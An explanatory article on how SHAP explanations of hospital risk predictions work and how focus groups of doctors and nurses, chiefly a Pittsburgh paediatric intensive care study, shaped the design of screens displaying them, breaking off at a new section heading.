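# How focus groups shape the display of SHAP explanations to clinicians

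## What SHAP values say about a prediction

Hospitals use statistical models to estimate, usually as a percentage, how likely a patient is to die, deteriorate or return soon after discharge. Many of the more accurate models combine hundreds of measurements from the patient's record in ways that nobody can follow by reading the model itself, so researchers have developed separate methods for explaining the predictions. One of the most widely used, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), divides a single prediction among the measurements that went into it, so that a screen can show which of them raised the estimated risk and which lowered it. Some designers have shown trial versions of these screens to focus groups, in which a handful of doctors or nurses criticise the designs in a moderated discussion.

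*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) describes work with a model of this kind at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. The model estimates the risk that a child in intensive care will die in hospital, and is meant to give 24 hours' warning. Suppose it estimates one child's risk at 20%, and the doctor asks why. An answer could help the doctor judge whether to believe the estimate, and it might point to something that needs attention.

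The Pittsburgh model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees (100 in this case), each a branching series of questions about the patient. It has 146 inputs, called features, which need not be raw measurements. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, can supply several features, such as the latest value and the rise since the lowest value. The team also cut numerical features into bands, so the forest received entries like "Cr change from min > 0.35". On the 2016 admissions, which were not used in training, the model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen child who died had a 94% chance of a higher score than a randomly chosen child who survived. That is a strong result, but it doesn't answer the doctor's question about this child.

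A global explanation ranks the features by how much they matter to the model across all patients, while a local, or instance-level, explanation covers the prediction for one child. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that a feature that matters a great deal overall may matter little in a given case. For example, a coma score might rank first globally while one child's risk comes almost entirely from the kidneys. The Pittsburgh team chose instance-level explanations because they expected intensive care staff to want to check single predictions. Among these, they chose a feature-relevance explanation, which scores how much each feature moved the prediction. They also wanted a model-agnostic method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs and so works with any model, because a hospital could then update its model over time with little change to the screen.

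### Dividing a prediction between two measurements

SHAP explains a prediction relative to a baseline risk, which is the model's average prediction over a reference set of patients. The baseline can be thought of as the risk the model would give a child it had no information about. A feature's SHAP value is the part of the difference between the baseline and the prediction that SHAP assigns to that feature. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, give an example with an average risk of 10% and a patient at 15%. SHAP assigns +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications, which add up to the five-point difference.

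An invented example with two features shows where such shares come from. The model's baseline risk is 2%. Its expected prediction is 10% given only a low coma score (a sign that the child responds poorly or not at all), 4% given only rising creatinine, and 20% given both. The 18 percentage points above baseline have to be divided between the two features, but what each one adds depends on whether the model already has the other. The coma score adds 8 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes after creatinine. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share out the gains of a cooperative game among its players, averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders.

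| Order in which the model receives the values | Low coma score adds | Rising creatinine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score first, then creatinine | 8 points (2% to 10%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Creatinine first, then coma score | 16 points (4% to 20%) | 2 points (2% to 4%) |
| Average, which is the SHAP value | 12 points | 6 points |

The sum comes out as it should: 2 + 12 + 6 = 20. For a model with any number of features *M*, the same calculation reads

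$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the SHAP value of feature *i*, *N* is the set of all features, and *S* is a coalition, meaning any group of features that leaves out *i*. $f(S)$ is the model's expected prediction given only the values of the features in *S*. The square bracket is what feature *i* adds to that coalition. The fraction in front is the proportion of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, the only coalitions are the empty one and the one containing the other feature, and each gets a weight of one half.

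A single SHAP value per feature doesn't show how much of that value comes from interactions with other features. Alone, the low coma score adds 8 points and the creatinine adds 2, but together they add 18. The Shapley value splits the extra 8 points equally between them. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, acknowledge this limitation and offer SHAP interaction values, which report the joint part separately. For this child, they would show 8 for the coma score, 2 for creatinine and 8 for the pair. This requires one number for every pair of features, which comes to more than ten thousand for 146 features.

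### Why these shares and no others

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, justifies averaging over orders by listing three properties that the shares should have. Local accuracy requires the baseline and the shares to add up to the prediction. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to receive a share of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its share does not fall. The paper uses earlier results in game theory to prove that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

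Earlier methods already satisfied missingness, but consistency is harder to satisfy. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show how an otherwise sensible method can fail it. Their first model scores a patient 80 if the patient has both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. With a quarter of patients in each of the four possible groups, the average score is 20, so there are 60 points to explain for a patient with both symptoms. An older method goes down the decision tree and credits each feature with the change in the average score at its branch. The tree splits on fever first, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. The second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, so the tree splits on it first, and the older method cuts its share from 40 to 25, while SHAP raises it from 30 to 35.

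The same paper reports a small test of whether people find the SHAP division natural. Thirty-four people recruited online saw the first model, presented as a disease risk that had risen from 20 to 80, and divided the 60 points as they thought best. The most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. This was about the easiest possible case, with two features in identical roles, so it does not show whether a nurse would find a division among 146 features natural.

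The uniqueness proof also requires first deciding how the model should handle a feature whose value is unavailable, and there is more than one way to do this.

### Withholding a measurement

Most models cannot run with arbitrary features left blank, so the software simulates withholding a value by substituting values from the reference patients. The Pittsburgh forest had a "missing" category for every feature, but that category records that no value was available for the patient, not that the software withheld one. The model can learn from missing values, since staff may order fewer tests for children who look well, and "missing" can then receive its own SHAP value.

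Barda (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of User-Centered Explanations for Machine Learning Model Predictions*, the doctoral dissertation behind the Pittsburgh study, illustrates the SHAP calculation with an imaginary flu model. The average person has a 10% probability of flu, while one patient with a temperature of 102.3°F, a cough, fatigue and no runny nose has a 75% probability. To find what fatigue adds to the other three values, the software keeps those values, replaces the patient's fatigue value with one from a randomly drawn training patient and runs the model. It repeats this several times and averages the results. If the average is 60%, fatigue adds 15 points to that coalition, or set of other feature values. The software does the same for the other seven coalitions and takes a weighted average of all eight contributions. The final explanation attributes +35 points to temperature,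 +20 to cough, +15 to fatigue and −5 to the absence of a runny nose.

The reference patients both stand in for withheld values and set the baseline. If the reference set for the child at 20% held only ventilated children, with an average prediction of 25%, the SHAP values would sum to −5 percentage points instead of +18, with no change in the child or the model. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a patient in a public heart disease data set whose SHAP values sum to −0.19 on the probability scale, which they equate with a risk about 36% lower than the "average" patient's. Both figures can hold only if that average is near 53%, which is specific to the data set and would mislead anyone who took it for an ordinary person's risk. Sometimes the baseline is the model's prediction for an artificial patient. When Barda tested the software, the reference set was a single artificial patient with the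 median value of every feature.

Borrowing values one feature at a time can also produce implausible patients when features depend strongly on one another, which is a known source of misleading results. *shapr* (2025) describes software for a version that corrects this problem.

### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LIME

Computing SHAP values exactly requires the model's output for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Two features form four coalitions, counting the empty one, while the 146 features of the Pittsburgh model form about 9 × 10<sup>43</sup>. Each coalition would need many runs of the model to average over the reference patients. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) treats exact computation as infeasible for models with a relatively large number of features.

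KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their 2017 paper, evaluates only a sample of coalitions. It treats each one as a data point and fits a linear regression from the presence or absence of each feature to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values if a coalition of *s* features out of *M* gets the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

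These weights are largest for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With four features, a coalition of one or three has a weight of 0.25, and a coalition of two has a weight of 0.125. In the software version that Barda documented, the default sample was 2,048 coalitions plus two for every feature that varies, or 2,340 for a model with 146 features. The result is an estimate that can vary somewhat between runs. Sampling has improved since. *PolySHAP* (2026) recommends choosing coalitions by leverage score, a measure of how strongly a data point can influence a regression. For KernelSHAP, this makes every coalition size equally likely.

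TreeSHAP gives exact values, but only for models built from decision trees. As it moves down a tree, it tracks the proportion of all coalitions that would reach each leaf, so it doesn't have to run the coalitions one by one. Lundberg, Erion and Lee report that it explains a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. It saves the most time when someone wants explanations for every patient at once. According to the 2019 paper, sampled estimates for a kidney disease data set with 10,745 visits and 333 features would take almost two days of processor time. TreeSHAP works on a random forest like the Pittsburgh one. If the hospital later replaced the forest with a neural network, it would have to replace the explainer too, but the screen could stay the same because both methods give one share per feature.

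LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, is the older model-agnostic alternative to SHAP. It makes thousands of altered copies of the patient, runs the model on each, and fits a short linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real patient. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. The weights in that list come from a linear model that only approximates the original near this patient, and they need not add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME solves the same kind of regression as KernelSHAP but weights the altered copies by rule of thumb, so it can violate local accuracy or consistency.

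Barda compared SHAP and LIME on 500 patients from each of two hospital data sets, one for readmission and one for infant death. The median gap between explanation and prediction was always zero for SHAP, while for LIME it varied with the settings and the data set. With 5,000 samples per explanation on the readmission data, SHAP took 0.11 seconds on average and LIME took 1.90. Barda chose SHAP based on these results, though the comparison somewhat favours it. KernelSHAP is constrained to produce the correct sum, so a zero gap shows that the software works but not whether the individual shares are good. Using a single artificial reference patient also kept SHAP's computing time low, and Barda warned that larger reference sets might slow it considerably.

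### What a SHAP value is not

In the earlier example, the child's predicted risk is 20%, with 12 points for the coma score and 6 for creatinine. The six is the average of two differences: withholding creatinine lowers the expected prediction by ten points, from 20% to 10%, if the model still has the coma score, and by two points if it doesn't. A doctor might reasonably conclude that bringing the creatinine back to normal would cut the risk by six points, to 14%, but this is wrong even as a statement about the model. It is further off as a statement about the child, because the model has learned associations in past records and not the effects of treatment.

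A feature's SHAP value can change from patient to patient, unlike the points on a bedside scoring chart. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's fixed weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. In most other models, it can also depend on the patient's other features. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from heart disease prediction. In one, a 43-year-old patient had a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and most patients of about that age had values between −0.3 and −0.1. In the other, which compared a patient with the 50 most similar patients, people of the same or nearly the same age had positive values in some cases and negative values in others. A nurse who sees on Monday that a certain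 rise in creatinine accounted for six points therefore cannot assume that the same rise will account for six points in Tuesday's patient, unless the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each feature.

### The chart that the software draws

The best-known chart in the SHAP software at the time of the Pittsburgh study was the force plot, a horizontal strip that shows how features move the prediction away from a baseline. The SHAP project defines this baseline, the "base value", as the average model output over the training data. Features that raise the prediction appear as red segments and those that lower it as blue ones, and the length of each segment shows the size of the feature's SHAP value. For the child in the example, two red segments of 12 and 6 points would raise the prediction from 2% to 20%.

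A newer chart, the waterfall plot, shows the same information in rows. It starts from the average output at the bottom, and each row moves the total right or left until it reaches the prediction at the top. Each feature's name and value appear beside its row. The documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot* lists a default limit of ten rows. Features appear in order of the size of their contributions, and the smallest contributions share one row. With 146 features, the plot would name nine and combine the other 137.

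A clinician who saw either chart on a ward computer would lack much of the information needed to interpret it. The scale may be in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) instead of percentages. This is the SHAP software's default for classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular program for tree models, and it would show the child's risk as a move from about −3.9 to −1.4. According to the SHAP reference page, the force plot converts such numbers into probabilities only if the programmer selects that option. The label "base value" doesn't specify which patients make up the average. A label such as "Cr change from min > 0.35" omits the current creatinine, the size of the rise and when it happened. The lumped row may be short because its 137 features matter little or because large groups of them cancel out, and the chart looks the same in both cases.

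The charts also cannot show what would happen if a value changed. The waterfall documentation illustrates this with a model that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 sharply lowers the predicted probability, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. The documentation's second chart, which covers many people, shows that the pattern is general but does not explain it. A doctor in intensive care usually has no time for this kind of follow-up. Some of the clinicians in the Pittsburgh focus groups found the force plot confusing.

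## Planning and running the focus groups

Barda and colleagues in Pittsburgh made many of their design decisions before any clinician saw a force plot. They first asked who would use the explanation and in what circumstances. Their answers narrowed down what the screen should show, and they left the remaining decisions to the focus groups. Few teams have worked this way. For a 2025 scoping review, Dusseljee-Peute and co-authors searched three large databases for studies of how end users took part in designing explainable decision support for hospitals, and only 11 met their criteria.

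### Questions to answer before drawing a screen

In the team's framework, *who* needs an explanation, and *when*, *where* and *why* they need it, help determine *what* the explanation contains and *how* it looks. Earlier frameworks had concentrated on who the user is and why they want an explanation. Barda and colleagues added the time and place because clinicians are unlikely to use decision tools that interfere with their work.

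*Who* covers what people know and how they relate to the system at that moment. An intensive care doctor who helps choose the model's inputs acts as a designer, while the same doctor on a night shift is an end user with different needs. *When* and *where* cover the stage of the project and the working conditions, such as time pressure and the available computers. *Why* has four possible answers: people may want to check a prediction, improve the system, learn something from it, or make sure it meets a legal or moral standard.

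The team first answered these questions from the research literature and its own experience with predictive models. The team expected the users to be critical care staff with limited knowledge of statistical models, working under time pressure with constantly changing data. These users would want to check single predictions and learn something that could help with a decision. The team therefore chose an instance-level feature-relevance explanation.

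The team called this a "why not" explanation, meaning one that contrasts the prediction with some other result. SHAP fits that label only loosely because it explains why the prediction differs from the baseline, while a doctor who expected a risk of 5% and sees 20% wants to know why the prediction isn't 5%.

The team didn't know which supporting data clinicians would need, or how much detail they would want at once, which the framework calls dimensionality. It also found little published evidence on how best to present feature-relevance explanations.

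### The model that the clinicians discussed

The focus groups discussed predictions from the random forest, which used the 146 of 422 original features that had at least some predictive value. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.94. Barda reports that 93 of the 4,910 hospital stays in the data (1.9%) ended in death. When deaths are this rare, a model can rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms, so Barda also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This area summarises precision (the share of flagged children who die) across all levels of recall (the share of dying children whom the model flags). Random guessing would score about 0.02, and the forest scored 0.78. With the same features, a naive Bayes model, a simple method that treats each feature as independent evidence, scored 0.92 on the ROC measure but only 0.19 on this one.

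A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, did almost as well as the forest with only eight features, reaching 0.94 and 0.76. The test data contained only 51 deaths, too few to separate the two models, and the 95% confidence interval for the forest's 0.94 runs from 0.90 to 0.99. The team chose the forest, which scored highest, and said it had not tried to build the best possible model. That was reasonable for a study of displays, but it gave the clinicians a harder display to judge. Eight features would have fit on one chart, making much of the discussion about grouping and scrolling unnecessary.

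The 0.94 probably overstates the model's performance. For children who died, the team used records up to 24 hours before death, but for survivors it used everything up to discharge. A child about to go home usually looks well, so this comparison is easier than telling two sick children apart in the middle of their stays. Participants counted the high score in the model's favour, so some of the trust they expressed came from that easier comparison.

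### Five mock-ups and the choices they varied

The team built five mock-ups of the display as interactive web pages, which differed in five design choices. One was whether each bar stood for a single feature or a group of features, such as everything derived from creatinine. Another was how to organise the bars, which could be left ungrouped, split into those that raised the risk and those that lowered it, or sorted by type of assessment (laboratory tests, physical assessments, and demographic details together with use of health care). Sorting by assessment roughly separated what staff can change from what they can't, since treatment may change a laboratory value but not a child's age.

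The mock-ups also varied in dimensionality. Some showed a fixed amount of detail, while others let the reader scroll to more items or hover over a group to see its features. The team compared showing risk as a probability with showing it as odds, where a 20% risk becomes 0.25, or one death for every four survivors. It also compared the force plot with the tornado plot, whose horizontal bars are ordered by size and point one way for raised risk and the other way for lowered risk.

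| Mock-up | Unit | Organisation | Dimensionality | Risk format | Plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single features | None | Scroll | Odds | Tornado |
| 2 | Feature groups | Raised or lowered risk | Scroll and hover | Probability | Tornado |
| 3 | Feature groups | Raised or lowered risk | Fixed | Probability | Force |
| 4 | Single features | Raised or lowered risk | Scroll | Probability | Tornado |
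| 5 | Feature groups | Raised or lowered risk, and type of assessment | Scroll and hover | Probability | Tornado |

Two or three options for each choice gave 48 possible combinations, too many for any group to discuss. But using only five mock-ups made the effects of some choices hard to separate. Odds appeared only in mock-up 1, the only one without grouping. The force plot appeared only in mock-up 3, the only one with a fixed display that readers couldn't scroll. The nurses later tended to prefer a fixed display and found the tornado plot easier to read, but no mock-up combined the two. The team partly made up for this by asking participants about each choice separately at the end.

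### Running the sessions

Barda held three sessions at the children's hospital between March and June 2019, each lasting about 90 minutes. Christopher Horvat, a co-author who works in critical care there, recruited 21 participants through professional contacts, and they joined whichever session suited their schedules. The first session had three attending physicians (senior doctors with final responsibility for patients) and two fellows or residents (doctors in training). The second had six attendings and two fellows or residents, and the third had eight nurses.

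| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 5 | Questionnaire on clinical experience, knowledge of predictive models and attitudes to them |
| 30 | Presentation on how the team developed the model, then a discussion of first impressions |
| 50 | Brief training in reading the explanations, then discussion of each mock-up and side-by-side comparisons |
| 5 | Questionnaire on the preferred option for each choice, with a ranking of the choices by importance |

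One or two researchers moderated while another took notes. Participants had printouts of the mock-ups to write on, and the team collected these at the end. For each mock-up, the moderator's guide began with "How would you summarize why the model made this prediction?" and then covered whether any predictor made no sense, what information was missing and what would be useful in the participant's job. The team showed mock-ups 1 to 3 as one set and 4 and 5 as another, and asked participants to compare the designs after each set.

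The schedule was tight. Fifty minutes for five mock-ups allowed ten minutes each, or just over a minute per person in a session of eight, before subtracting time for the training and the comparisons. The training also affects how to interpret the results, because participants judged the charts minutes after someone had shown them how to read them. A nurse who first sees such a chart during a night shift would not have that help. Participants said that staff would need training, and one warned that colleagues might take the chart as advice to act on the factors it listed.

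The team transcribed the recordings and coded them, labelling each passage by subject so that an analyst could find everything participants said about a topic such as the risk format. Barda drafted the list of codes from the framework and added codes for whether participants found the model credible, useful and easy to use. Harry Hochheiser, the dissertation's supervisor, then independently coded one of the three transcripts. The two discussed and resolved their differences, and Barda recoded all the transcripts and the written comments.

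This gave a second opinion on one-third of the transcripts. The main analyst had also designed the mock-ups and run the sessions, and the codes came from the same framework that had produced the designs, so remarks that didn't fit the framework were easier to miss. Barda's codebook has a code for participants who needed help to interpret the display, but it excludes momentary confusion that a participant quickly resolved alone. This exclusion could hide a problem, because a few seconds of confusion at each reading matters in an intensive care unit.

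### What physicians and nurses wanted

Physicians expected to use the model before or during rounds (the daily visits to each patient) to decide whom to see first and to investigate patients who worried them. One attending physician described seeing new patients first, then those on heart-lung support, then the others in more or less random order. A risk score could rank that last group. The explanation would then show the doctor whether a high score came from something the team already knew about.

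Nurses wanted to know when a patient's condition had changed and to have information that would let them intervene or justify calling a doctor. One thought a number from the model might help with doctors because "I get push back all the time." But nurses also had bad experiences with automatic alerts. One described an existing sepsis screen that went off at every set of vital signs, or every two hours. Each time, the nurse had to call doctors, who were getting irritated.

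Nurses, more than physicians, asked to see the trend in risk, because a recent rise mattered more to them than a score that had been high for days. A chart of SHAP values breaks down the difference between a prediction and the baseline, not the change since yesterday. If a child's risk rises overnight from 15% to 20%, the longest bars may belong to a condition the child has had for weeks, while the new problem gets a short one. Subtracting yesterday's SHAP values from today's would explain the change, provided the model and the baseline stayed the same, but none of the mock-ups did this. Barda concluded that the final display was meant for physicians and left the best way to present the model to nurses for later work.

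Knowledge of modelling also changed what people asked about. Of the 20 participants who answered questions about this knowledge, 17 knew what a risk prediction model was, eight had used one in practice and six had helped to develop one. Eleven had never heard of machine learning or knew little more than the term. Participants with more knowledge asked how the team had chosen its patients and cleaned its data, and whether the model was better than PRISM, an established score for the risk of death in paediatric intensive care. One suspected that the model was overestimating a risk because two of the main contributors to that risk were closely related.

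Participants at every level of knowledge compared the explanations with what they knew of medicine. One said an arterial pressure of 250 seemed physiologically impossible. Participants also objected to a high predicted risk based on a low coma score in a sedated and paralysed child, since the drugs would explain the score. They suggested improvements to the model itself, such as adding medications and setting normal ranges by age. The team had not expected clinicians to want explanations for this purpose. It was one of the more useful results of the sessions, because a few clinicians looking at a chart found faults that the model's overall score had not exposed.

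### Weaknesses of the Pittsburgh sessions

Barda and colleagues acknowledge that all the participants came from one hospital and that the sessions lacked a mix of clinical roles. Recruitment is a further reason for caution, because six of the 20 respondents had helped to develop a risk prediction model, probably a far higher proportion than in an ordinary intensive care unit. People recruited through a researcher's own contacts may also be more interested in the project, and more polite about it, than colleagues who did not take part.

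All eight nurses attended the same session, so the study can't separate nurses' views from the effects of that one conversation. If one confident nurse had argued early for a simple display and the others had gone along, the transcript would look much the same as if all eight had held that view independently. The doctors' sessions have a similar problem, since trainees sat with the senior doctors who might supervise them. The written questionnaires offer some protection because each person filled them in alone, but they did so after 80 minutes of discussion.

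The sessions collected opinions but did not test comprehension, and a participant can like a chart while misreading it. The moderator did ask participants to summarise why the model had made a prediction, but once one person had answered aloud, nobody could tell whether the other seven would have got it right. Klünder (2025) describes a similar problem in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, where people asked whether they need an explanation tend to say yes because they see no downside to having one.

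The sessions also could not show that SHAP was the right kind of explanation, because all five mock-ups used it. Barda and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first study to verify that healthcare providers would receive these explanations well. Twenty-one volunteers at one hospital received them well, but none saw the same patient with a different kind of explanation, or with only the raw data and a risk score.

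### Separate groups for nurses and doctors

Helman, Terry and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Multidisciplinary Clinical Users in the Design*, planned their focus groups around clinicians' roles. They recruited 23 clinicians at one American hospital: 11 nurses, nine physicians, and three nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Each of two rounds had a group of nurses, a group of prescribers, and a mixed group. The online sessions lasted about an hour. The display that participants discussed forecast a patient's risk of becoming unstable, named physiological states that might be contributing, such as low arterial tone, and recommended actions. It did not use SHAP, but as with SHAP, clinicians had to decide whether to believe a score and the reasons given for it.

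Between rounds, the researchers moved the trends in vital signs to the left of the display because people read from left to right. They also let users collapse the recommendations, which some participants had seen as a threat to their professional judgment. Nurses valued the display as objective support when reporting a worsening patient to a doctor, much as in Pittsburgh. Prescribers were more concerned about understanding the recommendations and about trainees who might stop thinking for themselves.

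The groups also raised a concern that the moderator's guide did not cover. Relatives at the bedside watch the monitors, and participants worried that families would lose trust if staff went against a recommendation on the screen. In response, the researchers added a way to black out that part of the display. A questionnaire would probably have missed this concern, since nobody had thought to ask about it.

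The groups were small, with two to five people each, and one of the nurses' groups had only two. Attendance across the six sessions adds up to 23, the total number of participants, so nobody came back for the second round. The people who had asked for changes therefore could not say whether the new version addressed their concerns. Helman and colleagues report differences between professions but don't compare the mixed groups with the separate ones, so the study doesn't show whether nurses speak differently when doctors are present.

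*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026) reports a smaller study at a German university hospital. Four resident physicians and four intensive care nurses attended separate sessions, partly so that the physicians would not influence the nurses. The display was a mock-up, with invented data, of a system that would recommend ventilator settings. The top level, next to the recommendation, showed the system's certainty and a warning about unusual input values. A second level, available on request, showed which inputs the system had, how much each one mattered, and a simple rule that approximated the recommendation.

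The German sessions combined discussion with a basic test of whether participants could read the explanations. Participants looked at each explanation in silence, then answered factual questions as a group, such as which input had an importance of 80%. After choosing among alternative versions, each person rated how understandable, suitable and attractive the explanation was. Physicians and nurses both read the importance chart correctly and preferred a version with seven bars. The physicians also rated it suitable for clinical work. The nurses mostly found it easy to understand but tended not to think it suitable for their work, and they were content with the top level alone. The Pittsburgh sessions gave no way to tell whether nurses preferred less detail because they found the rest hard to follow, but the German results ruled out that reason, at least for this chart.

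When a group answers together, one person can still answer for all four. The two groups also differed in more than profession. The physicians belonged to a research group involved in the project and had helped with earlier stages, while the nurses were new to it and had a longer introduction. The physicians met first, and all four rejected the simple rule because they thought it would give users a false sense of security, so the researchers never showed it to the nurses. Separate sessions kept the physicians from influencing the nurses in discussion, but the physicians' opinions still affected what the nurses saw.

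Jeffery (2017), in *Statistical Modeling Approaches and User-Centered Design for Nursing Decision Support Tools*, first studied how nurses already gather information about patients at risk of cardiac arrest. In 15 individual interviews and a focus group, with 18 nurses in all, the nurses described drawing on the patient, other people and technology in no consistent order. A display that makes sense only when read in one sequence would suit them badly. Jeffery and others also ran a participatory design exercise, in which hospital nurses helped to make the design instead of commenting on one that researchers had drawn. Barda and colleagues suggest that a similar exercise might have brought out points that their own sessions missed. They also note that the nurses in Jeffery's exercise wanted to see trends in risk. Nurses in the Pittsburgh session also asked for this, and because the two groups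 were studied with different methods, the request is less likely to be an accident of that session.

### When another method works better

Focus groups are good for comparing designs and raising concerns the researchers had not foreseen. Individual interviews take less staff time. Klünder compared the methods at a German IT company whose employees used a personnel management program. Two focus groups of six people took a little over 70 minutes each, or about 14 hours of participants' time, while 18 interviews took about four hours. The interviews produced the most distinct needs for the time spent. A survey with 188 usable responses collected more needs in total, but many were repeats. These results may not apply to a hospital, and the number of needs people list doesn't show which ones would matter in use.

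Interviews also let each person judge an explanation without hearing anyone else's opinion. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Each saw the same prediction explained by SHAP, by a counterfactual explanation (a change in the patient's values that would alter the prediction) and by Anchors, a method that gives a short rule for the prediction. Most preferred SHAP for its chart. They found Anchors too superficial, and they valued counterfactuals for suggesting action, though Haas and colleagues caution against reading treatment steps from them. The Pittsburgh sessions lacked this kind of comparison, but both studies measured satisfaction and not whether participants read the explanations correctly.

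In a think-aloud session, one clinician uses the display and says what comes to mind. This method works better when a team wants to find exactly where a reader goes wrong, including the brief confusions that the Pittsburgh coding rule excluded. Haas and colleagues describe a think-aloud study of sepsis treatment advice in which clinicians weighed parts of the system's recommendations against their own judgment, rather than simply accepting or rejecting them. People rarely describe their own habits that precisely when a moderator asks about them.

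Clinicians sometimes can't say what explanations they need. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian team for 18 months. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. When the developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need, the answers were of little use, even with mock-ups. The developers then began showing the prediction in the clinic without an explanation, after the clinicians had decided on the infant's care. With the first infant, everyone agreed with the system and nothing happened. With the second, the clinicians were slightly worried but the system gave a risk of 1%, and one of them asked to see what the model had seen.

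The developers also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same sign. So the team built a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch, which let the clinicians go back to the footage and judge for themselves. The graph was useful with the eighth infant, whose risk the system put at 76% but the clinicians considered low. After watching the video again and doing a further assessment, the clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to follow the child more closely.

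This study involved three clinicians and nine infants, and the clinicians could check the model against a video. For a risk prediction based on 146 features, there is no video to check, and the closest equivalent is a plot of the raw measurements, which the Pittsburgh participants used a great deal. Mock-ups may also have worked better in Pittsburgh because most participants already knew what a risk prediction model was and had set aside 90 minutes, while the Norwegian clinicians were unfamiliar with AI and were often thinking about their patients.

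Teams can combine these methods. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) describes a project on decision support for moving patients out of intensive care. The developers held a workshop with clinicians, interviewed several of them, and then followed one on rounds to see which factors came up before a decision. Simulation belongs later, when a team has a working display and wants to know whether anyone looks at it or acts on it. Jung cites research in intensive care suggesting that clinicians' opinions of an explanation may not match how much it influences their decisions. For this reason, Barda tested the finished Pittsburgh display in a laboratory.

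### A procedure for a design team

The steps below keep the order of the Pittsburgh study and change the parts that caused trouble there or in the later studies.

1. Follow clinicians on rounds and through a nursing shift before drawing anything. Then answer who, when, where and why separately for each role. If the answers for doctors and nurses differ as much as they did in Pittsburgh, plan for two displays or for one with two levels.

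2. Decide which questions the groups will settle, and keep content apart from appearance. A participant in the workshop for *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) noted that some clinicians jump between what information they need and how they want to see it. A moderator can deal with this by finishing one subject before starting the other.

3. Prepare two or three mock-ups that show the same patient and differ in one choice at a time. Include a version without an explanation. Add a second patient whose prediction has a misleading cause, such as a low coma score under sedation, and see who notices.

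4. Recruit at least two groups for each role, with four to six people in each and most of them from outside the project. Keep trainees apart from the senior doctors who supervise them. Hold a mixed group afterwards, because doctors and nurses will have to discuss the same screen.

5. Begin with an open question about what participants would want to know, before showing any design. In Klünder's study, participants named more needs, and more varied ones, when they spoke freely first and saw a list of categories afterwards.

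6. Show each mock-up before teaching anyone to read it, and have participants write down their answers alone. One question could be which item raised the risk most. Another could be how far the risk would fall if the creatinine returned to normal, which a chart of SHAP values can't answer. Discuss the design only after collecting the answers, and then give the training and repeat the questions to see how much it helps.

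7. Have two people code every transcript, including one who had no part in the design. Record which comment led to which change, and keep the views of each role separate, including those of people who disagreed with their group.

8. Revise the display and show it both to some of the same people and to new ones. When a round produces only small changes, move on to individual sessions with a working version and real cases.

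## Showing the predicted risk

The clearest result of the Pittsburgh focus groups was that everyone wanted the risk as a percentage. Mock-up 1 gave it as odds, the number of deaths expected for each survivor, and one participant "actually took out a calculator" to work out the percentage. Another mixed the two scales by speaking of "an odds of death of 12%", though a 12% risk corresponds to odds of 0.14. The same person said the child was ten times as likely to die as the average child in the unit, but six times is closer, since about 2% of the stays in the study's data ended in death. A third participant mentioned odds that had been 1.6 three hours earlier. Those odds mean a 62% risk, but a tired reader could take the figure for 1.6%.

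Barda adds that participants seemed to need more effort to read proportions, such as 0.31 for 31%. The preference for percentages is convincing because it was unanimous and the mistakes also support it. But nobody asked the participants to choose between 31%, "31 in 100" and "about 1 in 3", a choice designers are more likely to face.

### How people read risk numbers

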